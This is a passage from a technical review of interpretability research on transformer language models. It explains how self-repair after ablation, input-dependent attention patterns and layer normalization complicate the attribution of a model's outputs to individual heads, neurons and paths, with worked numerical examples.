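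Accuracy is the same in both cases, so the 2016 deletion experiments couldn't distinguish them. We can distinguish them by comparing each later component's direct effect before and after the removal, or by removing the head again with the later components frozen at their original outputs. Freezing makes no difference if the redundancy is passive, but it lowers the lead from 2.7 to 2 if the later components actively compensate.

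### The Hydra effect

McGrath and colleagues compared direct effects before and after removal in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". They measured each layer's direct effect on the model's top token and the total effect of resample ablation on that layer.

For most layers and prompts, the total effect of ablating a layer was smaller than the layer's direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, since ablation removes the layer's output and may also disrupt later layers. The two measures were poorly correlated except in the late layers.

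McGrath and colleagues ablated the attention layer at depth 18 and measured every layer's direct effect again. The attention layer at depth 20 then contributed much more to the answer, which they called the Hydra effect. Late MLP layers also changed. Many of them lowered the top token's logit in the intact model, and they lowered it less once an attention layer promoting that token was ablated.

Together, the two responses restored about 70% of the lost logit at the middle layers, where they were strongest. An attention layer there with a direct effect of 1 would therefore have a total effect of about 0.3. At layer 23 of 32, the ablated layer's direct effect explained 92% of the variation in the response, and nearly all of the response came from the MLP layers. Attention contributed more when an earlier layer was ablated.

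Apart from the attention layer whose direct effect grew, the attention layers had almost the same direct effects as before, which favours the ensemble view. McGrath and colleagues describe the layers as "relatively loosely coupled". However, a direct effect measures only the part of a layer's output that points towards one token. The rest of the output could change without affecting this number, and later layers might use it. Csordás and colleagues measured changes in whole outputs and found large ones in Llama when they skipped a layer in the first half of the model. The loose coupling may therefore apply mainly to later layers.

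*Interpretability in the Wild* suggested that compensation comes from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. DeepMind trained this model without dropout, so dropout can't be necessary for compensation.

### Single heads and erasure neurons

Removing a whole layer is a drastic change, and prompts about facts are a narrow test. Rushing and Nanda therefore removed single heads and measured the effect on ordinary text, using a million tokens for Pythia 1B. They define self-repair as

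self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect

Resample ablation usually reduces a head's direct effect to about zero. In Rushing and Nanda's example, ablating a head with a direct effect of 0.5 lowers the logit by 0.2, so self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. They use the term breakage for cases where the head was helping and self-repair is negative, which means later components did worse without it.

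Most heads have a large direct effect on only a few tokens, so the study examined the top 2% of tokens for each head. On average, many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, across several model families and sizes. But the amount varied enormously between tokens, even for the same head. It ranged from almost none to more than the head's original direct effect, in which case the model did better without the head. One head in Pythia 410M often had a large direct effect, but the size of that effect had no clear correlation with the result of removing the head. One therefore can't correct an ablation score by assuming that a fixed share of every loss, such as 70%, gets repaired.

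Part of the repair came from the final normalization and part from individual MLP neurons. Suppose a head adds x to a logit, and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7x. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. Rushing and Nanda call the subtraction "erasure" and its disappearance "anti-erasure".

A few neurons can account for much of this repair. After one head in Llama 7B was removed, on over 40% of tokens a single neuron, out of 11,008 in its layer, restored at least 10% of the head's direct effect. But the neurons that repaired most differed between prompts. In Pythia 160M, no neuron was among the ten biggest repairers on more than 16% of the tokens examined. Many other neurons also changed slightly in ways that largely cancelled out, so a short list of erasure neurons leaves out much of the response.

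### Backup heads and copy suppression

Researchers first saw compensation in a task called indirect object identification. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small should predict "Mary". Three attention heads, called name movers, copy that name to the output. *Interpretability in the Wild* found that when these heads are ablated, other heads, called backup name movers, copy the name instead.

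*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) applied both the before-and-after comparison and the freezing test to this case. Removing the three name movers lowered Mary's lead over John only from 2.57 to 2.29 logits, while the combined direct effect of eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Freezing the backups at their original outputs lowered the lead by a further 0.57, which is good evidence that they actively compensate for the removal. That drop is only about half of the 1.11 the backups had added, so other parts of the model probably compensated for some of the freezing too.

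Copy-suppression heads, which McDougall and colleagues identified in 2023, lower the logit of a token that the model is about to predict if that token appeared earlier in the text. When the name movers are removed, the model predicts "Mary" less strongly, so these heads suppress it less, which offsets some of the loss.

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, separated these responses on the same task. In GPT-2 XL, removing ten name-copying heads produced 0.97 logits of repair. Other heads and MLP layers supplied 0.51 of this and weaker copy suppression 0.32, with the rest due to normalization. They then removed about 0.8 logits of direct effect from each of six Pythia models:

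| Pythia model | Direct effect removed | Restored by weaker copy suppression | Restored by other heads | Restored by MLP layers | Restored by normalization | Fall in the right name's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.17 | −0.01 | 0.12 | −0.07 |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.05 | 1.11 | −0.09 | 0.05 | −0.23 |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.03 | −0.03 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.48 |
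| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.56 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.58 |

Removing the heads slightly improved the three smaller models, while the three larger ones lost over half of what those heads had supplied. The source of the repair also differed between models of similar size. It came mostly from weaker suppression in the 410M model and entirely from other heads in the 1B model.

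The other heads can change even when their net response is small. In the 12B model, their changes added up to only 0.07 logits, but freezing the 34 heads that accounted for most of the helpful changes increased the damage by 0.30. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues suggest that helpful and harmful changes may partly cancel in larger models, though they haven't tested this. Their comparison covers one templated task and one trained model of each size, so it is weak evidence about how repair varies with size in general.

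### Switching on or easing off

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the components that compensate for a removed one are already active in the intact model. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the preference for the right verdict.

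Ahmad and colleagues moved these neurons in steps from their value on a true statement to their value on the matching false one, and vice versa, rather than deleting them. Some steps went beyond this normal range. At each step, they measured how much various later neurons and directions contributed to the verdict. Within the normal range, these contributions changed roughly in a straight line. Lines fitted to three steps explained 65–91% of the variation at two others, depending on the model. A component that switched on only after another was lost would have contributed the same amount at first and then suddenly more.

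Of 81 later directions, 68 responded reliably, and 52 of those counteracted the main neurons. They did so less when the main signal weakened, and with a large enough change they began to shift the output toward the right verdict. On this account, zero, mean and resample ablation are different points on the same scale, and the data determine which point applies to a given prompt.

Ahmad and colleagues chose the 81 directions because they raise or lower the model's scores for words about truth and falsehood, so the figure of 52 is weak evidence about components in general. They also studied the name-mover task in GPT-2 small, where seven of the ten heads they could test followed the same rule.

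Even if later components respond linearly to earlier ones, the components aren't independent. A later neuron that always subtracts in proportion to an earlier signal still changes when we remove that signal. But a linear response would make compensation easier to measure, because a researcher could estimate it from small, realistic changes without deleting anything.

Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, 2026) found opposition of this kind between whole layers, without removing anything. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer's output tended to point partly against the previous layer's, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. If the two outputs are equally large, the second cancels about a fifth of the first. The opposition occurred mostly in the first two-thirds of each model, and only between adjacent layers.

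To test for cause and effect, Patrawala and colleagues rescaled one layer's output before the next layer read it. When they doubled the output, the next layer opposed it more strongly. When they removed it, the next layer instead wrote in the missing output's direction, most clearly in the early layers. This pattern is hard to reconcile with an ensemble whose members make independent errors. But it can't fully explain self-repair, because GPT-2 self-repairs without showing it.

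### Why models might compensate

A language model never loses a layer in normal use, so the ability to compensate for a missing one looks like a waste of parameters. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training occasionally breaks components, which would favour networks that can compensate for the damage. They haven't tested this.

Rushing and Nanda prefer iterative refinement as the explanation, the same idea that Greff and colleagues proposed for image networks. If each layer reduces the error in the model's current prediction, removing a head leaves a larger error for later layers to correct. A head that copies names might also leave a signal that the name has been copied. Without that signal, the next head able to copy the name would do so.

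Two of their experiments fit this explanation. When they gave the backup name movers the stream that the ordinary name movers normally read, the backups began copying names. When they added a head's own output to its input, some heads wrote less towards the right token. But other heads wrote more, and some basic kinds of head, such as those that attend to the previous token, don't seem to be repaired at all. So refinement may explain compensation for some tasks but not others.

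Training on a particular task can increase self-repair. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, a 2025 study of fine-tuning, reports that repair of one name mover grew steadily during further training on the name task, then changed abruptly. The training also strengthened the circuit, so there may have been more to repair.

### Could ablation itself produce the effect?

An ablation can put a model into an internal state that no input would produce. Rushing and Nanda found that part of the self-repair seen after ablation is a mathematical side effect of normalization, though they had first assumed it was purposeful. They warn that other instances of self-repair may be equally uninteresting. They advise against zero ablation, which changes the size of the residual stream most, and suggest path patching as an alternative to replacing a component's output everywhere.

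One can check for this by comparing an ablation with an equally large but meaningless disturbance. In *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, Kousar and Zia (2026) replaced a block's output in image classifiers with its average, and compared the damage with that from the same change with its entries shuffled. In MambaVision, which combines attention with another kind of block, the two did almost equal damage. In DeiT-Small, a pure transformer, the real ablation did up to 4.2 percentage points more damage. So an ablation score sometimes mostly reflects how sensitive a network is to any disturbance at that point.

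Gong and colleagues ran a similar check on the backup heads, ranking heads by how much more their removal mattered once the name movers were gone. The ranking identified the known backups with a score of 0.94, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. They then repeated the test, replacing the name movers with 16 other sets of three heads chosen to do similar damage at similar depths. The score fell to 0.40. The backups' response therefore depends on which heads are missing, which a general reaction to damage wouldn't explain.

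Some interventions can still mislead by giving the right answer through the wrong route. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) provides a way to study these by giving a real model extra pathways that have no effect on the test prompts. Since the researchers know what they added, they can check which methods detect the misleading interventions.

Another approach is to corrupt the input and leave the network intact. Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, trained small attention-only transformers only on clean number sequences such as 2, 4, 6, 8, then tested them on sequences with some of the numbers corrupted. With 40% of the sequence corrupted, the larger model still predicted the next number correctly about half the time.

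Garg and Beck restored the original activations at one position at a time to see where the recovery happened. In the first layer, this had about 20 times as much effect at corrupted positions as at clean ones. By the fourth or fifth layer, it had more effect at clean positions. The same general shift appeared in five language models with 1 to 32 billion parameters on question-answering tasks.

Garg and Beck call this related to, but distinct from, repair after ablation. A number sequence with 40% of its entries corrupted still contains many examples of its rule, so the model may recover by using this redundancy in the input, without any component making up for another. Their results show that models tolerate corruption they weren't trained on, but aren't direct evidence of a Hydra effect. Two other studies give better evidence that compensation isn't purely an artefact. Patrawala and colleagues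 observed opposing layers in unaltered runs, and Ahmad and colleagues found the straight-line response while the main neurons were within their normal range.

### How self-repair changes attribution scores

**Direct effects** come from a single run of the intact model, so self-repair can't change them. But they can overstate a component's net effect. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, the head's score is 1 and the neuron's is −0.7. Both scores accurately measure what each component wrote, but the head's net effect on the logit was only 0.3. A backup component that wrote nothing in the intact run gets a score of zero.

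A component's total effect includes compensation by other components, so it can make an important component look unimportant. McGrath and colleagues suggest that more important components are more likely to withstand ablation. Rushing and Nanda are less worried about how this affects finding circuits, because a few components usually matter far more than the rest and would still stand out if compensation halved their scores. Components near the cutoff for inclusion in a circuit are more likely to be wrongly included or excluded.

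Gradient scores measure the response to a small change, so they can detect a neuron that always opposes a signal but miss a backup that reacts only to a large loss of signal. Gong and colleagues prove that a completely dormant backup can have the same activation, gradient and ablation effect in the intact model as a head that does nothing. In the name-mover task, the best standard measure they computed from the intact model scored only 0.67 at identifying backups, compared with 0.94 for their own method.

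Path-specific effects depend on whether we freeze the compensating components. In the example above, removing the head lowers the logit by 1 if we freeze the neuron and by 0.3 if we let it respond.

Compensation also makes it unsafe to add up the scores from separate ablations. In GPT-2 small, removing the name movers and their backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects. Joint damage can also be smaller than the sum. *Accordion* (2026) tested eight sets of three layers in a model that runs some of its layers twice, removing the second runs separately and then together. The joint damage was only 15–33% of the sum for four sets and 96–104% for the other four. A smaller joint effect could mean that the layers rely on one another, so that removing any one of them already disrupts much of what the others do.

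## Attention: paths whose route depends on the input

Changing an earlier component may change the content that a later attention head reads from the same positions, or it may change which positions the head reads from. A sum over paths can account for the change in content, because a head transforms content linearly, but not for the change in positions.

Let X be a matrix with one row per token position, each row holding the residual stream at that position. To decide how much position i should read from position j, a head computes a query from row i and a key from row j, and multiplies them to get a score:

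s_ij = (x_i W_Q) · (x_j W_K) / √d

Here W_Q and W_K are learned matrices and d is the length of the query. A softmax then turns the scores into the attention pattern P:

P_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ_k exp(s_ik)

The weights in each row of P are positive and add up to 1. The head's output is PXW, where the learned matrix W determines what the head copies and how it writes that information to the stream. If P stays fixed, doubling X doubles the output. But P also depends on X, through a product of two terms and an exponential.

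### Freezing the patterns

Elhage and colleagues suggest a thought experiment in which we run the model twice. We record every attention pattern on the first run and force the model to use the recorded patterns on the second. In a network with no MLP layers or normalization, the second run is linear. With two layers of one head each,

X₁ = X + P₁XW₁
X₂ = X₁ + P₂X₁W₂

and substituting for X₁ gives

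X₂ = X + P₁XW₁ + P₂XW₂ + P₂P₁XW₁W₂

Without the nonlinear MLP blocks, the output of a two-layer transformer with one attention head per layer is an exact sum of 2² terms, one for each path. With H heads in each of L layers, a path goes through one head or the skip connection at every layer, so there are (H + 1)ᴸ terms of the form P_path X W_path, where X is the input. P_path, the product of the attention patterns along the path, determines which positions the information comes from, and W_path, the product of the weight matrices, determines how that information is transformed.

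The last term in the two-layer sum behaves like a single head with the pattern P₂P₁ and the matrix W₁W₂, which Elhage and colleagues call a virtual attention head. If both real heads put 0.9 of their weight on the previous token and 0.1 on the current one, the virtual head puts 0.81 on the token two places back, 0.18 on the previous token and 0.01 on the current one. Elhage and colleagues often saw heads that attend to the previous token but none that attend two tokens back, perhaps because virtual heads already move information that distance.

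"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" tested how much virtual heads matter by freezing the attention patterns of a two-layer attention-only model and limiting the number of heads a path could go through. Allowing paths through two heads improved the loss only a little. The paper suggests that virtual heads may matter more in larger models, which have many more of them.

The sum is exact, but its terms aren't independent. The second layer's head computes P₂ from X₁, which includes the first head's output. Changing the first head can therefore change the term P₂XW₂, even though that term's path skips the first head.

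### Path length and rank collapse

Dong and colleagues used this expansion to ask which path lengths matter. A model with L layers of H heads has C(L, l) × Hˡ paths through exactly l heads. With 12 layers of 12 heads, 144 paths have length one, out of about 2.3 × 10¹³ in total, and 38% of all paths go through a head in every layer. Most paths are long because each layer has twelve heads and only one skip connection. In Veit and colleagues' count, by contrast, the average path entered half of the blocks.

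Dong and colleagues expect the long paths to contribute little because of an effect they call rank collapse. An attention pattern averages vectors from several positions, which makes the positions more alike. Without skip connections the similarity compounds, because positions with similar vectors also have similar attention patterns, so the next layer's averages are even more alike. They prove that each layer then roughly cubes the differences between positions. Ignoring constants, a difference of 0.1 becomes 0.001 after one layer and 10⁻⁹ after two. The proof requires fairly small weights, but when they removed the skip connections from the language models BERT, ALBERT and XLNet, the positions quickly became alike in all three.

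This result doesn't carry over directly to long paths in an intact network, where each head computes its pattern from a stream that the skip connections keep varied. The patterns along a long path therefore needn't become more and more alike. Multiplying many patterns still tends to average out differences between tokens, but not necessarily at the cubic rate. Dong and colleagues also derived an upper bound for networks with skip connections, but they describe it as "vacuously large".

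They therefore tested paths directly. They trained three small transformers in the usual way, then computed each model's answers from a random sample of paths of a single length:

| Task | Size of model | Accuracy with paths of length one |
|---|---|---|
| Recall random binary labels for the tokens of 500 sentences | 6 layers, 2 heads each | above 0.8 |
| Sort eight letters | 6 layers, 2 heads each | above 0.6 |
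| Decide which of ten points lie on the outer boundary of the set | 6 layers, 3 heads each | above 0.65 |

Long paths did little better than guessing. Paths of length zero were no use either, since they bring in nothing from other positions.

These tasks are far simpler than predicting text, and the models' residual streams had at most 250 dimensions. The path formula also omits MLP layers. A more basic problem is that a path of length one can depend on several layers. If it goes through a head in the sixth layer, it uses an attention pattern computed from the first five layers' outputs. Those layers may have done the difficult part, working out where to read from, but the test attributes the result to the short path. Measuring what short paths can do by themselves would require recomputing their attention patterns without the other heads.

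### A decisive head with a score of zero

Suppose a model should continue "Uncle Bob met Aunt Sally. Aunt" with "Sally". An early head writes a tag at the position of "Sally" to record that the previous token was "Aunt". At the final token, a later head attends to a name with this tag.

To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume the later head reads only from the two names. "Bob" has a score of 2. The tag affects only the key at "Sally", raising the score there from 0 to 4. If the head read only from "Sally", it would put Sally's logit 5 above Bob's, and if it read only from "Bob", it would put Sally's logit 5 below Bob's.

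| Early head | Later head's pattern | Weight on "Sally" | Weight on "Bob" | Sally's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Recomputed | 0.88 | 0.12 | 3.8 |
| Removed | Frozen | 0.88 | 0.12 | 3.8 |
| Removed | Recomputed | 0.12 | 0.88 | −3.8 |

With the attention patterns frozen, every path through the early head scores zero, because the head has no direct effect and the virtual head that combines it with the later head contributes nothing. The later head therefore gets credit for the whole lead. But removing the early head changes the answer to "Bob". Self-repair can't explain this mismatch, because no other component makes up for the loss.

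Elhage and colleagues found a real mechanism of this kind in small attention-only models. An induction head looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token, attends to the token that came after it, and copies that token. It finds the right position because a head in the layer below has copied information about each token to the next position, where that information becomes part of the key. Elhage and colleagues call this K-composition. In Q-composition an earlier head affects the query. Virtual heads cover only V-composition, in which an earlier head affects the content.

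"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" first reported significant composition with only one first-layer head in the two-layer model it studied most closely. A bug in the code had affected this result, and the corrected results showed that two of the induction heads also relied on another head, which attends to the last several tokens. The test of virtual heads froze all the attention patterns, so the paper stresses that it shows nothing about how much Q- and K-composition matter.

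### From scores to weights

The scores can also be expanded instead of frozen. A score is linear in the stream at the reading position and linear in the stream at the position being read. So if 13 components have written to each position, the score is an exact sum of 169 terms, one for each pair of components. In the example, the early head contributes 4 points to the score for "Sally" under this expansion.

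Converting points of score into attention weight is harder, because each weight depends on the scores at all positions. Suppose three positions have scores of 2, 1 and 0, which give weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If we remove the first position, the other two weights rise to 0.73 and 0.27. The content at those positions now contributes three times as much to the output, although the content itself has not changed. A component that adds 5 to every score has no effect on the weights, however large its contribution to any one score looks.

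Competition can also hide a component's importance. Suppose two components each add 5 to the score of one position, and the only other position has a score of 0. The weight on the first position is 0.99995. Removing one component lowers it only to 0.993, but removing both lowers it to 0.5. The redundancy view predicts this kind of overdetermination, and here it arises within a single head, with no backup elsewhere in the network. Elhage and colleagues warn that gradients also miss such contributions, because a small change in the score hardly affects a weight that is already close to 1.

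A head with no matching token often attends to the first token, where there is usually little to copy. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) gives an example from a model with 12 layers of 12 heads. On the prompt "When Mary gave John the book, he thanked", removing one of the units that make up a head's queries moved its attention sharply to the first token. The largest change in any attention weight was 0.775. This was the clearest response among 2,160 combinations of prompt, head and pair of units, so it doesn't show that such large shifts are common.

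### Crediting queries and keys

Many circuit-tracing methods still freeze attention patterns. *ADAG* (2026) traces connections between MLP neurons and blocks gradients through queries and keys. *DifFRACT* (2026), which analyses an image generator, treats attention weights as constants and calls explaining them "a separate, harder problem".

In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic try to fill this gap in the company's attribution graphs, which show how features influence one another and the output. A feature is a direction in the stream that seems to represent a concept. The earlier graphs also froze the attention patterns. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph showed a strong connection from the first "Sally" to the answer,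 but not why the model had attended to that token. Kamath and colleagues write that for many prompts this omission "renders attribution graphs useless".

Kamath and colleagues solve this by writing the stream at both positions as a sum of features and multiplying out the attention score. Each term then belongs to a pair of features, except for some that involve biases and errors. In the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the important heads seemed to attend both to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles. To test this, they removed the feature for names of aunts and uncles from the keys of 3% to 10% of the model's heads. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts. When they froze the attention patterns of the other heads, they needed to alter fewer than half as many heads to get this result. They suspect that the other heads otherwise compensate by attending where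 they previously didn't, as in the Hydra effect.

Another example from Kamath and colleagues shows that the answer can depend on which heads carry the information. They asked the model whether the colour of a banana is yellow, and then whether it is red. Both answers drew on features at the word "banana", and differences between those features didn't explain why one answer was "Yes" and the other "No". But one set of heads attended to "banana" when the colour matched, and another set when it didn't. When they replaced "yellow" with "red" in the queries of these heads, the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". The same heads also seemed to check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23.

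These results come from a few prompts. The method also explains attention scores rather than weights, so researchers still have to inspect the other positions by hand to see why a head didn't attend to them. The number of chains of heads between two features also grows exponentially with the number of layers separating them. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by inserting features at every layer, so that each connection crosses only one attention layer. But this makes connections through MLP layers nonlinear, and they may hold only for the prompt being studied.

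Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, deal with the softmax directly. For a head that attends to a particular token, their method works in four steps:

1. Split the output of every earlier component into the directions that the head's queries or keys respond to.
2. Rank these pieces by how much they affect the attention weight after the softmax.
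3. Remove the highest-ranked piece and recompute the weight.
4. Repeat until the weight falls below a threshold.

Because it keeps removing pieces, the method can find both of the components that add 5 in the example above. An earlier version, which used a linear substitute for the softmax, found circuits that averaged 639 connections in GPT-2 small and 7,086 in Gemma-2 2B on the task with Mary and John. The new version reduced these averages to 154 and 215. It also defines the pieces more finely, so the change in how it handles the softmax may account for only part of the reduction. Removing pieces greedily doesn't guarantee the smallest possible set.

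Franco and colleagues also found that the circuit depends on the wording of the prompt. In GPT-2 small, it changed with the order of the names, even though the task was the same. Averaging the importance of paths over many prompts could therefore produce a circuit that the model doesn't use on any of them.

Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, keep the patterns frozen but still credit the components that shaped them. They treat both attention and MLP layers as lookups that select among stored or incoming values and add up the results. Starting from a logit, their method passes a head's credit back to the positions it read from. It then splits each position's share equally between the query, the key and the content, and credits the components that contributed to each.

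In the "Aunt Sally" example with two names, this method would give the early head a credit of about 1.4. That is better than zero but well below 7.6, the amount by which removing the head lowers the lead. The equal split is a convention, since nothing in the model determines how much of the credit belongs to the choice of position and how much to the content found there. Chen, Plaat and van Stein report that their results are stable under other settings.

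They checked the method on GPT-2 small, where earlier path patching had shown that one group of heads steers the name movers away from the repeated name by changing their queries. This group had a median rank of 1 among the inputs to the name movers' queries, but 10 among the inputs to their keys. So the method can identify which part of a head an earlier component acts on, which isn't possible with a single score per component.

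They also measured how strongly each component influences later attention heads. They used the spread of its contributions across positions, because adding the same amount at every position has no effect. In Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, the average rank correlation within layers between this measure and the damage from cutting the component off from later attention was 0.72 to 0.86. However, they tested only five components per layer and chose them to cover the range of scores, which makes a high correlation easier to get.

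Some of the credit was not specific to the task, because components in the first layer scored highly on every prompt, including control prompts in which no name was repeated. Chen, Plaat and van Stein compare these components to a constant bias and say that a component can contribute a lot without being necessary. They could separate this credit from task-specific credit only because they had matching control prompts.

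Other researchers are looking for better units of analysis than whole heads. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) divide the space shared by queries and keys into a few interpretable parts. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) splits the weight matrices, so that an attention score becomes a sum over pairs of query and key pieces.

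Researchers can also change the model to make its attention easier to explain. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trains models to attend to fewer positions. The sparse model needed 16.1 times fewer query-key pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads than ordinary GPT-2 to account for 90% of the attribution between features. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replaces attention layers with a sparse substitute made of simpler units. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* uses this substitute in the graphs it offers for the language model Qwen3-1.7B. Both methods explain an altered model, and the original may reach the same answer by another route.

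### Counting routes between tokens

Some methods ignore which head a path goes through and follow only its movement between token positions. At each layer, a route either stays where it is or moves to a later position. Jin, Dong and Li (2026), in *RIFT*, give the number of routes from a token to the answer position as

C(k + L − 1, L − 1)

where k is the distance in tokens and L the number of layers. In a 28-layer model, there are 28 routes from the previous token and about 3 × 10²⁷ from a token 100 positions back. A method that adds up all routes may therefore favour early tokens simply because they have more of them.

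Jin and colleagues compared several such methods with interventions on short retrieval tasks and questions about Wikipedia passages. They replaced one token at a time with a random alternative and measured how much the model's preference for the answer changed. Attention flow treats attention weights as pipe capacities and calculates how much could flow from each token to the answer. It ranked the tokens exactly from earliest to latest in 383 of 384 prompts for the Qwen3 models. Attention rollout multiplies the attention weights along each route and adds up the results for all routes. Its scores also depended mostly on position.

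Jin and colleagues' method scores a token by its single best route, and weak links in a route limit that route's score. These scores had a rank correlation of 0.52 to 0.68 with the measured effects, while attention flow, rollout and plain distance never exceeded 0.37. The measured effects were noisy, since the effects of two random replacements of the same token agreed at only 0.59 to 0.71.

This is evidence against adding up attention weights, but not against the exact expansion with frozen patterns. Jin and colleagues write that a token's influence would equal its rollout score if attention were fixed, but this leaves out the matrices W_path. Rollout keeps only the attention patterns, averaged over the heads in each layer. These are never negative, so an extra route can only raise a token's score. In the exact sum, a path's contribution can be negative or zero, and many paths can cancel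 each other out.

The success of the best route may also depend on the tasks and models tested. None of the models had more than 4 billion parameters, and most prompts required finding and copying a single letter, which suits a single strong connection. On these retrieval tasks, simply marking the tokens in the relevant records would have given a correlation of 0.65 to 0.70. Much of the method's accuracy therefore came from separating those tokens from the rest.

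In 94–100% of prompts, the best route for the token containing the answer moved between positions only once. A route with one move can still be part of a deeper computation. In one task, a key led to a word and the word led to a letter, so the model had to find the word before it could identify which letter to read. The route's single move, from the letter to the answer position, doesn't include that search.

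## Layer normalization: one scale shared by every path

Each normalization step divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Every component that has written to the stream affects that measure, so changing one component rescales what all the others contribute.

For a stream vector h with d entries, layer normalization computes

LayerNorm(h) = γ ⊙ (h − μ)/σ + β, where μ = (h₁ + … + h_d)/d and σ = √(Σ(hᵢ − μ)²/d + ε)

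Here γ and β are learned vectors, ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. RMSNorm uses the same formula without μ and β.

Most of this doesn't interfere with attribution. Subtracting the average is multiplication by a fixed matrix, γ is another fixed matrix, and β adds a constant. The next step is always a matrix multiplication, so we can fold all three into its weights without changing the output. As Heimersheim (2024) points out in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, both versions then reduce to dividing a vector by its own size.

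We can't fold in the division, because σ depends on the input. If the stream is a sum of components c₁, c₂ and so on, then (ignoring ε)

σ² = (1/d) Σᵢ Σⱼ cᵢ · cⱼ

This sum has a term for every pair of components. With 65 components, that makes 4,225 terms.

Suppose component A writes (3, 0), component B writes (0, 4), and a token's logit depends only on the first entry. Then σ is 3.54 and the logit is 3/3.54 = 0.85. B's direct effect is zero, but removing B lowers σ to 2.12 and raises the logit to 1.41. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) gives the general formula, which splits any change into a direct term that uses the original σ and an indirect term due to the new σ.

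### Batch normalization in the 2016 networks

The image networks of 2016 used batch normalization, which computes

γ(x − m)/s + β

separately for each feature. During training, m and s are the feature's average and spread over the current batch of images. At test time, the network uses stored values from training instead. Since m and s are then constants, the whole step is a fixed linear map plus a constant.

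Every s therefore stayed the same when Veit and colleagues deleted a block. The remaining blocks could still affect one another through their nonlinearities, but no common divisor rescaled them all. Rescaling can't explain why those networks tolerated deletion, though it could explain part of the tolerance in language models, where deleting a layer changes σ for every later block.

### How the factor offsets a missing head

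Rushing and Nanda isolate this effect with a head in the last layer of a Pythia model. Pythia's attention and MLP blocks in the same layer read the stream in parallel, so no other block can respond to a last-layer head, and any self-repair must come from the final normalization.

Let z be the final stream, w the direction of the right token, ΔH the change in the head's output, and S and S′ the final factors before and after ablation. The logit is z · w/S before ablation, and afterwards it is

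(z + ΔH) · w/S′ = (S/S′) × (logit + ΔDE)

where ΔDE = ΔH · w/S is the change in the head's direct effect. Subtracting the original logit gives

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE

Suppose the logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and ablation removes all of that effect and makes S/S′ equal 1.02. The first term is 0.02 × 15 = 0.30 and the second is 1.02 × (−0.5) = −0.51. The logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5, although no other component has changed its output. A ratio of about 1.034 would restore the logit, and a larger one would raise it above its original value. Rushing and Nanda saw such rises when they zero-ablated a last-layer head in Pythia 160M that had been promoting the right token.

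The ratio exceeds 1 when ablation shortens the stream. Removing an output H altogether reduces the stream's squared length by

|H|² + 2H · (rest of the stream)

This is positive unless the other components strongly oppose the head. When a head strongly promotes the correct token, other components probably promote it too, which makes the reduction larger.

Rushing and Nanda measured the ratio for another last-layer head in Pythia 160M, using the 2% of a million tokens on which the head's direct effect was greatest. The ratio exceeded 1 on 90.66% of these tokens under resample ablation, 98.75% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. This order is expected, because zero ablation puts nothing in place of the removed output. They chose this head because it shows the effect well. In GPT-2 small, they found a head for which all three kinds of ablation affected the ratio similarly.

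Rescaling affects the gap between tokens much less than it affects a single logit. In the example, suppose the closest rival has a logit of 13 and the head contributed nothing to it. Ablation reduces the right token's lead from 2 to 1.02 × 1.5 = 1.53. Rescaling adds 0.29 back to the right token's logit but only 0.03 to its lead. It also multiplies all the logits by the same number, so it can't change which token comes first (unless the model adds different constants to the logits afterwards). The final normalization therefore can't explain why a model keeps its top prediction when a component is missing.

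### The share of self-repair due to normalization

Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalization accounts for perhaps 30% of self-repair, but they measured the repair as a share of the head's direct effect. For each token, they divided the repair due to normalization by the direct effect, limited the result to between 0 and 100%, and averaged. The average was around 30% in many layers. If a head has a direct effect of 1 and self-repair restores 0.6, with 0.3 of that coming from normalization, then normalization restores 30% of the direct effect but accounts for half of the self-repair. They treat their 30% figure as a sign that the effect exists, not as a precise estimate.

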